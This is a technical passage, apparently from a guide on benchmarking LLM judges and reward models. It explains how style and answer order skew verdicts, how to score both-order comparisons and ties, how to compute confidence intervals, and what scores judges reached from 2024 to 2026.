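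The average of all nine cells is even less informative on its own. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as a judge that guessed every time.

The model assumes that rewriting an answer leaves the margin for its content unchanged, which is doubtful for concise answers. In mathematics, the concise versions average about 320 tokens and the Markdown versions 720. A concise version may omit the working that a judge would use to confirm the solution, so some of the drop may come from weaker evidence rather than a preference for elaborate answers. In chat the gap is proportionally much larger, at about 40 tokens against more than 400. Land and Bikel point out that an answer forced to be short can be so much less useful than a detailed one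 that its brevity outweighs the flaw planted in the detailed answer, which makes some RM-Bench labels doubtful.

### The first results, from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Most did worse than guessing on hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Normal minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 28.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 20.2 |
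| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −1.8 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 38.7 |

Skywork had the highest overall average, 70.1%, but URM was only 0.1 points behind, and style affected it much less. Skywork's average includes a score of 95.7% on safety questions, while its mathematics score fell from 65.9% on normal pairs to 28.4% on hard ones. An average that leaves out the safety questions would therefore be a better measure of correctness.

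The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes behaved almost like the imaginary judge that looks only at style. It did little better than guessing when the two answers had matching styles, and it chose the wrong answer about 85% of the time when that answer was more elaborate. It had learned from the votes which presentation people like, but very little about which answer is correct.

High accuracy on hard pairs isn't enough, as SOLAR's results show. It had the best hard score among the 20 models with the highest averages, but it did worse when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, which suggests a slight preference for plain answers. A Tülu reward model trained on another preference dataset, Nectar, is a more extreme case. On mathematics it scored 63.6% on hard pairs, more than twice Skywork's figure, but 47.8% on normal pairs and 32.1% on easy ones. It couldn't distinguish right solutions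 from wrong ones, and its preference for plain text raised its score on the hard pairs. Such a model would score similarly on LLMBar's adversarial groups, and those results wouldn't show why.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on RM-Bench predicts the performance of models trained with that reward model. Across tasks in mathematics, code and safety, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The result is promising, but it comes from only four reward models, all trained in a similar way, and is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

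### Current judges

Style now has very little effect on the strongest judges' accuracy on these pairs. Li and colleagues had each judge compare all nine pairs for each of 500 RM-Bench questions in both orders, for a total of 9,000 verdicts per judge. GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, scored 91.8% on normal pairs and 90.1% on hard ones. The drop of 1.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.2, so it is probably real but small.

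JEV fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, a drop of 8.8 points (interval 7.1 to 10.6), which is about five times as large. The 8-billion-parameter version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 70.6% on the hard pairs, the lowest of the three, although it did best at choosing among four answers on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. The first Skywork model scored 46.6% in 2024, but the two are built on different base models and were tested on different samples of questions, so the gain is only a rough indication of progress.

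GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 9.9% of hard pairs and 8.2% of normal ones, so most of its errors on hard pairs come from weak verification or faulty labels rather than the wrong answer's elaborate style. JEV's error rates were 23.4% and 14.6%, so the change in style accounts for more than a third of its errors on hard pairs. Removing JEV's preference for style would still leave its error rate 6.4 points above GPT-6 Astra's, which is the gap between them on normal pairs, where the styles match.

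Results by subject show both failures. JEV beat GPT-6 Astra by 10.1 points on easy chat pairs, where the correct answer was more elaborate, but trailed it by 9.1 points on hard ones, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. Its lead on the easy pairs probably came from a preference for detail, which favors the correct answer there, rather than from better fact-checking. On hard pairs in code and mathematics, it trailed by 21.8 and 23.4 points. Checking a program or a solution takes more work than spotting a false statement, and a judge that hasn't done this work favors the correct answer only slightly, so even a small bias toward style can reverse its verdict.

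JEV was also confidently wrong more often when style misled it. When it gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, averaged over both answer orders, it was wrong on 1.5% of easy pairs and 7.9% of hard ones. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would miss those errors.

### When style predicts the label

A grid protects against shortcuts only if it is complete. An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They took their 21 judges' verdicts on 87 attributes, including correctness, and used the labels on three-quarters of a dataset's pairs to learn a new weight for each attribute. They then tested the weights on the remaining pairs. The judges did not reread the answers, so only the weights given to their existing verdicts changed.

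Across 17 datasets, this reweighting raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. Several judges reached near-perfect agreement on RM-Bench. Cao and colleagues link this to clear style differences in their RM-Bench pairs, which made the labels easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49. If every dataset counts equally, the gain on RM-Bench must have been about 29 points.

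Style alone can't produce that result on the complete grid, because any rule based only on these three styles scores 50% over the nine cells. For any two styles, such as concise and Markdown, one cell pairs a correct concise answer with a wrong Markdown answer, and another cell does the reverse. A rule that always prefers one of these styles gets one cell right and the other wrong. Where both answers have the same style, the rule is no better than a guess.

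This leaves two possible explanations, and both may apply. The sample may have covered only part of the grid, for instance by mostly pairing concise correct answers with elaborate wrong ones. The fitted weights could then have favored plainer answers because those were usually correct. Or much of the improvement may have come from the attributes concerned with correctness. If a judge notices an error but gives too much weight to presentation, new weights that put correctness first would improve its choices without relying on style as a clue.

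The experiment shows that the judges' attribute verdicts contained enough information to recover the RM-Bench labels, so at least some of their original errors came from how they combined those verdicts. It doesn't show that the judges had checked the content or that an ordinary judge uses the same shortcut. The reweighted judges could learn from thousands of labels whether elaborate answers tended to be right or wrong. An off-the-shelf judge doesn't have that information unless its training included similar pairs.

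Testers could separate the explanations by fitting the weights twice, once with only the style attributes and once with only the correctness attributes. If style alone predicts the labels in new pairs, the sample has a shortcut. This check is useful for any set of style-crossed pairs, especially one that samples only a few cells to save money. Including equal numbers of each cell and its mirror image removes the simplest shortcut before testing begins.

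### Choosing a construction

Pairs with sampled errors and matching styles are best for measuring verification, as in JudgeBench or on the diagonal of RM-Bench's code and mathematics grids. Planted errors suit factual questions that have no automatic checker, as long as the tester confirms the error and compares the two answers' lengths. Planted errors test whether a judge notices a particular false statement, which is often easier than following a long argument to the point where it goes wrong.

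LLMBar's neighbour pairs test whether a judge compares each answer with the exact instruction. GPT-4 improved on them when given a few simple rules, which suggests that a judge can fail these pairs without lacking knowledge. The score should appear next to the score on LLMBar's natural pairs, because a judge that merely prefers plain answers could also do well on the adversarial ones.

To measure how much style changes a judge's verdicts, testers need the full grid and should report easy, normal and hard accuracy separately for each subject. However, RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss other preferences. They found one reward model that strongly favoured code with no explanation attached. Tone is also worth varying, since Hosking and colleagues found that people missed more factual errors in confident text. Testers can add a confident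 and a cautious version of each answer in the same way, as long as both keep the original claims.

For code and mathematics, testers can build both tests from the same material. They start with same-model pairs that a program has checked, rewrite both answers in each style, and run the checker again to confirm that rewriting hasn't repaired or introduced an error. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, three styles require 18 verdicts per question and two styles require eight. Using two styles therefore lets testers cover more than twice as many questions with the same number of verdicts, and it still shows whether a judge prefers the more elaborate answer when it is wrong.

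## Running the judges and scoring their verdicts

In 2024 the AI company Skywork released an LLM judge with 8 billion parameters, which Tan and colleagues tested on JudgeBench. They showed it each of the 350 pairs in both orders, and their figures imply that 440 of its 700 verdicts (62.9%) were correct. Its published score is 53.4%. If we leave out the pairs on which it contradicted itself, it was right 65.8% of the time. All three percentages come from the same verdicts, so readers need to know how the testers counted.

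A test run has six steps:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings.
2. Show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers.
3. Extract a verdict from each output and translate "A" or "B" back into the answer it refers to.
4. Record ties and unreadable outputs separately from wrong verdicts.
5. Combine the two verdicts on each pair by a rule chosen in advance.
6. Report the score with an interval for sampling error.

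*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of a model, input template, instructions, sampling settings, serving software and the parser that reads the output, so changing any of these creates a new judge.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Tan and colleagues set it to zero to make their results reproducible, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. Suppose a judge that replies with a single letter picks the correct answer in some pair 60% of the time at its normal temperature. At zero it would pick that answer every time, so the test would overstate how reliable the judge is in normal use. Testers should use the temperature they intend to use in practice and average over repeated runs if noise is a problem.

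Repeated runs can't replace the swap in step 2, because a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the small model Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again in the same order (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet it favored one of the two positions, choosing it in about 69% of its verdicts.

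### Combining the two orders

JudgeBench uses this rule:

| Verdicts on a pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answer twice | Correct |
| Correct answer once, tie once | Correct |
| Wrong answer twice | Error |
| Wrong answer once, tie once | Error |
| Correct answer once, wrong answer once | Error |
| Tie twice | Error |

Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs in the top two rows. Single-order accuracy is the share the judge gets right when it sees each pair once. Testers who have run both orders can average the two single-order figures.

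Other studies combine the verdicts differently. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires the correct verdict in both orders and gives no credit for one correct verdict and a tie. *Before the Action* (2026) averages the two verdicts, so two equally strong verdicts that contradict each other score half a point. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a judge that contradicts itself grades each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher grade wins. The resulting score measures the whole procedure, including the extra grading, though this may be a sensible way to run a judge.

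### What guessing scores

The score of a judge with no knowledge depends on the scoring rule. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict is right half the time in each order, so it is right in both orders with probability 1/4. It contradicts itself on half the pairs and is wrong in both orders on the remaining quarter. The values in the table hold if the correct answer appears first half the time.

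| Judge with no knowledge | Single-order accuracy | Both-orders accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Always chooses the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Picks A, B or a tie at random | 33% | 33% |
| Sticks to one answer for an irrelevant reason | 50% | 50% |

A judge that guesses at random can score higher under JudgeBench's rule when ties are allowed, because a tie in one order doesn't cancel a correct verdict in the other. If the judge ties with probability t and otherwise flips a coin, its expected score is (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4, which peaks at 33% when t = 1/3.

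Mistral-7B, a small open model, came close to the 0% case. When Tan and colleagues asked it for only a verdict, it chose the first answer 624 times out of 700 and scored 7.4%. It chose the first answer both times on at least 274 of the 350 pairs, so the score does not mean that it chose wrong answers 93% of the time.

An uninformed judge that never ties and contradicts itself on a share c of the pairs has an expected score of (1 − c)/2. This is 25% for coin flips and reaches 50% only if the judge never contradicts itself. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when asked for a bare verdict. Tan and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, which assumes the 50% baseline.

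GPT-4o got 178 of the 350 pairs right. If it contradicted itself on 30 of the other 172, its consistent verdicts would split 178 to 142, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. Tan and colleagues published inconsistency rates only for fine-tuned judges, so we don't know the real number. But 30 contradictions would be under 9% of the pairs, and the median judge in Norman and colleagues' study reversed itself on 17% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o could therefore probably distinguish some correct answers from incorrect ones, but it was still a poor judge because it failed on nearly half the pairs.

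An uninformed reward model scores 50%, more than an uninformed judge, because it can't contradict itself when the two answers are swapped. Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, nine points above the company's 8B judge, and both are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But the judge's single-order accuracy was 62.9%, so the reward model's whole lead comes from the penalty for contradictions. That penalty is fair if users need verdicts that don't depend on order, but the lead doesn't show that the reward model is better at recognising correct answers.

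### Separating contradictions from errors

The Skywork judge never tied or gave an unreadable output. It was right in both orders on 187 pairs (53.4%), right in only one order on 66 (18.9%) and wrong in both orders on 97 (27.7%). It was therefore right on 65.8% of the 284 pairs with consistent verdicts. An uninformed judge would have been right on about half of these, so the Skywork judge had some ability to verify answers.

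Every contradictory pair contains exactly one correct verdict. For a judge that never ties, this gives a simple conversion:

single-order accuracy = both-orders accuracy + half the contradiction rate.

For the Skywork judge, that is 53.4 + 9.4 = 62.9% after rounding. The conversion also helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues, who left out ties and scored one verdict per pair, measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on JudgeBench at 67.6%. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 38.0% of the pairs, which implies a both-orders accuracy of about 48.6%. Tan and colleagues measured 50.0%. The two studies used different prompts and treated ties differently, so the match is partly luck, but the counting method explains most of the apparent 18-point gap.

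Contradictions can come from position bias or indecision, and the total votes for A and B help distinguish the two. A pair with consistent verdicts produces one vote for each position, so any surplus for one position comes from contradictory pairs. If A means the answer shown first, the 8B judge chose the first answer twice on 31 pairs and the second answer twice on 35, which suggests no general lean. Skywork's 70B judge had almost as many contradictions, but chose the first answer twice on 52 pairs and the second twice on only 12. Skywork's prompt for both judges included an instruction not to let the order influence them, so such an instruction is clearly not enough to prevent position bias.

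Judges often reverse more of their verdicts when the pairs are harder. In Norman and colleagues' study, the reversal rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest judges tested, reversed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because JudgeBench pairs have a right answer.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that showing pairs in both orders and counting disagreements as ties lowered scores on LLMBar's adversarial pairs by 3 to 13 points. By the conversion above, this drop corresponds to contradictory verdicts on roughly 6% to 26% of the pairs. The paper describes this as discarding correct verdicts. Those verdicts were correct, but the judge reversed them when the answers changed places, so the lower scores reflect a weakness the judge already had.

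### Ties, truncation and unreadable outputs

PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge with 7 billion parameters, scored 13.1% on JudgeBench. It called a tie in 479 of its 700 outputs, gave no readable verdict in 62, and chose an answer in only 159. Even if all 159 choices had been correct and on different pairs, PandaLM would have scored only about 45%.

Many pairs were also too long for PandaLM, which accepts 2,048 tokens of input. The two answers alone average more than 1,100. When a pair didn't fit, Tan and colleagues cut text from the start of both answers, because the final result usually comes at the end. PandaLM then received two different conclusions without all the reasoning behind them, which made them harder to check, but we can't tell from the experiment how many of the ties this caused.

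The other early fine-tuned judges had similar problems. JudgeLM-7B, which also needed truncated answers, gave inconsistent results on 59.7% of pairs. One version of Prometheus 2 produced 246 unreadable outputs, including "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". Apart from Skywork's, all the fine-tuned judges scored between 13% and 40%. These scores show that the judges were unusable on such material, but not that they preferred wrong answers. Fine-tuning even helped in one case, as the 7B version of Prometheus 2 scored 34.9% and Mistral-7B, the model it was built from, scored 7.4%.

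When a judge can declare a tie, its published inconsistency rate may include more than direct contradictions. PandaLM's rate is 29.1%, or 102 pairs. Direct contradictions in all 102 pairs would require 204 verdicts for A or B, but PandaLM gave only 159. The rate must therefore also include other mismatches, such as a verdict for A or B in one order and a tie in the other.

A tie is never the right verdict on a hard pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) notes that a tie between equivalent answers shows a judge resisting bias, while a tie between unequal answers may hide a real difference. Counting ties as errors is therefore reasonable here, but it can change which prompt looks better. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, collecting 204 verdicts per prompt. A neutral prompt gave 168 correct verdicts, 35 wrong ones and one tie. A stricter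 prompt gave 120 correct, 16 wrong, 67 ties and one unreadable output. With ties counted as errors, the stricter prompt lowered accuracy from 82% to 59%. Among verdicts that chose an answer, it raised accuracy from 83% to 88%. The stricter prompt would suit a system that can pass ties to a person, but not one that must always choose.

Testers can check for invented preferences by showing the judge two copies of the same answer and allowing a tie. Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge can find an error, because the test is easy. Qwen2.5-32B tied on all 102 identical pairs with both prompts.

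Some outputs may be unreadable only because the parser is too strict. Usami and colleagues rejected 211 of one model's 612 outputs because Markdown code markers around them broke the required format, though a more tolerant parser might have recovered them. Tan and colleagues let one judge continue if it hadn't reached a verdict within 4,096 tokens. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used a parser with four fallback methods and treated any remaining failures as missing. If a judge is right on 180 pairs, wrong on 120 and unreadable on 50, it scores 51% when failures count as errors and 60% when they count as missing. The first figure is safer as the main result, because excluding failures could raise the score of a judge that produces unreadable outputs on difficult pairs.

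### What to ask the judge to write

The simplest prompt has the judge give only a verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) allows the judge one character, A or B, and measures confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. This takes little compute, and the output is easy to parse. However, a model without built-in reasoning cannot write out the steps of a proof or program trace before answering. The paper's "evidence-first" prompt instructs the judge to check the facts before choosing, but it also allows only the letter.

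Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict can make its verdicts more consistent. In *Judging the Judges*, a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring guide cut the share of ties caused by contradictory verdicts from 32.8% to 12.5% for a Claude model. But more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, and on LLMBar, asking GPT-4 for an explanation made it slightly less accurate.

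The judge can also solve the problem itself before evaluating the answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it gave only a verdict and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. Its score rose in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but it got one fewer coding pair right. Solving first may not account for the whole gain, because the Arena-Hard prompt also allows ties and includes relevance, conciseness and creativity as criteria. For hard pairs, a prompt should state that correctness comes before these other qualities. Otherwise the test may penalise a judge for following its instructions.

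A prompt that helps one model may not help another. Mistral-7B scored 7.4% with the bare prompt because it nearly always chose the first answer, and 6.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt because it called a tie 618 times out of 700.

Separate scores remove the effect of order only if the judge sees one answer at a time. JudgeLM scores each answer from 1 to 10 but reads both in the same prompt, and its scores changed with the order of the answers. Scoring each answer in its own prompt avoids this but can produce ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points to cases where a judge's pairwise verdicts look decisive although its separate scores barely differ. On a hard pair, the decisive verdict may reflect an error in one answer that the judge detected only by comparing the two, or it may be a forced guess. Checking the verdict against the label and repeating the comparison with the answers swapped can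 help to show which explanation is right.

Testers also need to set how much a reasoning model thinks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges scored 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort on an accuracy classification task. But on JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort. Extra thinking can't improve scores much when a judge already gets nearly everything right, so testers should use pairs as hard as the ones they care about to choose the effort level.

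### Sampling error and paired comparison

A benchmark contains only some of the pairs that testers could have built, so another sample would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n independent pairs, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

A judge that scores 50% on 350 pairs has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, the interval is about ±15 points, so GPT-4o's 59.5% in coding is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 74%. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points at a score near 50% would take about 2,400 pairs.

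The standard error formula fails near 0% and 100%. At high effort, o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its accuracy is known exactly. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* uses the Wilson interval for such cases. For 42 out of 42, the interval runs from about 92% to 100%.

Showing 350 pairs in both orders gives 700 verdicts, but the sample size is still 350 because the two verdicts on each pair are not independent. RM-Bench's nine pairs per question are also related, so testers should treat each question as the unit of analysis. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

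To compare two judges, testers should run both on the same pairs and look at the pairs where only one judge is right, since the rest don't favor either judge. If judge X alone is right on x of the n pairs and judge Y alone is right on y, the difference in accuracy is (x − y)/n, with a standard error of about √(x + y − (x − y)²/n)/n.

GPT-4o got 198 pairs right with the Arena-Hard prompt and 178 with the bare prompt, a difference of 5.7 points. Both prompts were tested on the same pairs, so the uncertainty in that difference depends on how many pairs only one prompt got right. Treating the scores as independent ignores this and gives an interval of ±7.4, which would mean the gain could be chance. If only one prompt was right on 60 pairs, split 40 to 20 in favor of Arena-Hard, the interval would be ±4.3 and the gain would be significant. If there were 120 such pairs, split 70 to 50, the interval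 would be ±6.1 and the gain would not be significant. Both splits produce the same totals, so the verdicts on individual pairs are needed to tell whether the gain is significant.

Repeated runs can reduce the remaining noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which averaging cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2. But more runs can't correct for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.

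For hard pairs with a forced choice and balanced positions, reporting the contradictions is more useful than reporting Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues recommend leading with κ, but here it equals twice the single-order accuracy minus one, so it adds no information.

### What a report must state

Readers can compare two judges' scores only if they know:

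- the dataset version, the model that generated the answers, and the number of pairs in each subject
- the judge's exact version, test date, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit
- the full prompt, including whether it allows ties and asks for the judge's own solution
- whether any answers were truncated, how the parser extracted verdicts, and when the judge got another attempt
- whether the judge saw both orders, and how the testers combined the verdicts and treated ties and unreadable outputs
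- the number of pairs on which the judge was right twice, wrong twice or contradictory, with separate counts for every combination involving a tie or an unreadable output
- the guessing baseline under the chosen rule
- the interval for each score, the unit used to calculate it, and a paired interval for any claim that one judge beats another

Publishing the verdict on every pair, in each order, lets readers recalculate a score under a different rule.

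## What judges have scored from 2024 to 2026

When Tan and colleagues introduced JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of any ordinary chat model, judging 64.3% of the 350 pairs correctly when each pair was shown in both orders. In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured 92.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same pairs. The scoring was nearly identical, because Li and colleagues allowed no ties, and without ties JudgeBench's rule requires the correct verdict in both orders. However, the prompts were different, and many other recent scores come from showing each pair in only one order.

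### The first results

Tan and colleagues compared models by giving each one the same Arena-Hard prompt. The table shows both-orders accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

| Judge | Kind of model | Both-orders accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Ordinary | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 40.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | 47.1% |
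| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 64.3% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 65.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 80.9% |

Every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model, although o1-mini judged only five more pairs correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More elaborate judging systems also scored below the reasoning models. The multi-agent judge ChatEval scored 34.0%. Google's commercial evaluation service, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 44.6%, slightly less than the same model with the Arena-Hard prompt.

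Five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. The best of them, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, got the same number of pairs right as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the both-orders rule slightly favors reward models. A reward model with 2 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion, and Tan and colleagues suspect that the quality of the training data matters more than size.

JudgeBench was also harder than four older benchmarks. The JudgeBench paper tested five ordinary models on all five benchmarks, using the same prompt and scoring. The top score on JudgeBench was lower than the top score on any of the others, yet 31 points separated its strongest model from its weakest. In 2024, then, the benchmark left judges plenty of room to improve and still ranked them clearly.

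### The effect of thinking time

The three o3-mini results come closer to measuring the value of thinking than the 19-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, because only the effort setting changed while the model, prompt and pairs stayed the same. GPT-4o and o1-preview also differ in other ways, so the gap between them can't be attributed to thinking alone.

At low reasoning effort, o3-mini judged 247 of the 350 pairs correctly, compared with 268 at medium effort and 283 at high effort. Its errors fell from 103 to 82 to 67, so each increase in effort removed about a fifth of the remaining errors, even though the gain shrank from 21 pairs to 15.

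The 36-pair improvement from low to high effort is too large to be explained by sampling error. Logic puzzles account for 20 of those pairs. The 15-pair gain from medium to high is less certain. It would be within the 95% range expected from chance if exactly one of the two settings was right on more than about 60 pairs.

We can't tell from these results whether extra thinking helped o3-mini find more errors or only made its verdicts more consistent, since either would raise both-orders accuracy. The results also don't include how much more text the model wrote at each setting, so we can't work out how much accuracy rises when thinking time doubles.

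Effort labels also mean different things for different models. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and it failed on 25 pairs, compared with 67 for o3-mini at high effort. Their results contain another sign that thinking matters. They had models output only a verdict and probabilities, so models without built-in reasoning could not work through the problem first. GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on 58.3% of pairs and reversed its verdict on 26.3%. GPT-5.2, which could reason before replying, was right in both orders on 86.0% and reversed its verdict on 6.6%. GPT-5.2 is also the newer model, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

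### What training adds

Fine-tuning can improve a judge considerably. Skywork's 8B judge scored 53.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 40.9% for the Llama model it was built from. Its 70B judge scored 57.4%, compared with 52.3% for its base model. The Skywork judges used their own prompt, so training may not account for the entire gain. Even the 70B judge scored almost 16 points lower than DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model.

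A developer can also train a model to reason about pairs in particular. The method needs only pairs with known labels:

1. The model reads a pair and writes several separate judgments, each with its reasoning and a verdict.
2. A program compares every verdict with the label.
3. Training makes the outputs that reached the correct verdict more likely and the others less likely.

The program bases the reward only on the verdict. A model that guesses between two answers earns the reward half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning along with good. Giving the reward only when the model is right with the answers in both orders cuts a guessing model's chance of earning it to a quarter and penalises position bias. However, this doesn't stop a model from choosing consistently for an irrelevant reason.

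General training in reasoning does not guarantee that a model will judge well. Cao and colleagues tested three smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models scored 50.6%, 58.4% and 60.4% on a sample of JudgeBench pairs shown in one order, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, scored 81.2% on the same sample. Cao and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as errors, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others.

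Reward models have improved too. The 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 71.1% in Li and colleagues' test, about nine points higher than the company's 8B reward model from 2024. The two were built on different base models.

Some developers have instead trained judges to decide without writing anything. One of them, JEV, scored 78.6% with each pair shown in a single order. Li and colleagues then tested 21 open models of the same kind. Five beat JEV, and the best, Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter Decider, scored 82.6%. Specialised training helped these models. Over JudgeBench and two other benchmarks combined, nine tuned models built on Qwen3.8-27B scored between 85.2% and 89.0%, while the untuned model scored 83.5% when its choices were taken from the probabilities it gave each label. On JudgeBench alone, the untuned model scored 69.7%.

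A judge can therefore recognise many correct answers without writing out its working. The best of these judges still trailed GPT-6 Astra by more than ten points on JudgeBench, but the gap was less than one point on evidence-based fact-checking.

Reweighting a judge's verdicts on separate qualities raised agreement with the labels on most of Cao and colleagues' datasets but lowered it on JudgeBench. Average accuracy over 21 judges fell from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. All seven judges that started below 65% improved, but only two of the other fourteen did.

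This is probably because two answers from the same model differ too little in qualities such as tone, depth and detail for any weighting of them to identify the correct answer. When two judges had chosen the same winner on a JudgeBench pair, both gave a stable verdict on only 16% of the 87 qualities, compared with 41% for SHP, a collection of Reddit replies by different people.

Reweighting helped most on RM-Bench, but the sample there contained only one of the nine style combinations, a plain correct answer paired with an elaborate wrong one. Reweighting could therefore raise the score by favoring plain answers, which won't help a judge find the mistake in a calculation.

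### Scores in September 2026

Li and colleagues tested their judges on all 350 GPT-4o pairs. They ran nearly all the hosted reasoning models at low effort and counted failed outputs as errors. The single-order column uses one random order for each pair.

| Judge | Single-order accuracy | Verdicts reversed after the swap | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 0.9% | 92.9% |
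| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 3.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 5.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 6.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 12.9% | 82.6% |
| JEV | 78.6% | 11.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 24.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 74.3% | 22.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 71.1% | None | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 28.3% | 52.3% |

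The choice of column hardly matters for the strongest judges, but it changes the ranking lower down. Skywork-Reward-V2 is about five points behind Gemini 3 Flash when each pair is judged in a single order, but almost three points ahead when a judge has to be right in both orders.

A single random order can also overstate or understate a judge's accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash was right in both orders on 239 pairs and gave contradictory verdicts on 86. It got 266 pairs right in the order that Li and colleagues report, so it must have got 298 right, or 85.1%, with the answers swapped. JEV's accuracy after the swap works out to 80.6%. JEV therefore led by 2.6 points in the reported order and trailed by 4.5 in the other. Gemini 3 Flash is a point ahead when the two orders are averaged, but JEV leads by almost six points on both-orders accuracy.

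Cao and colleagues' September results cover several open models that Li and colleagues did not test. Their collection contains 617 JudgeBench pairs, more than either of the two published sets (GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's), so it must draw on both. They scored the judges on a held-out quarter of the collection and showed them each pair in only one order.

| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy on the held-out pairs |
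|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | 71.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 66.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 154 pairs, of which Kimi-K3 got 144 right and Qwen3.6-27B got 140. Kimi-K3's score has an interval of about ±4 points, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra isn't evidence that it judges better, especially as the two judges saw different pairs. The larger differences are more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a Qwen model despite having more than 400 times as many parameters, so size is a poor guide to how well a model judges.

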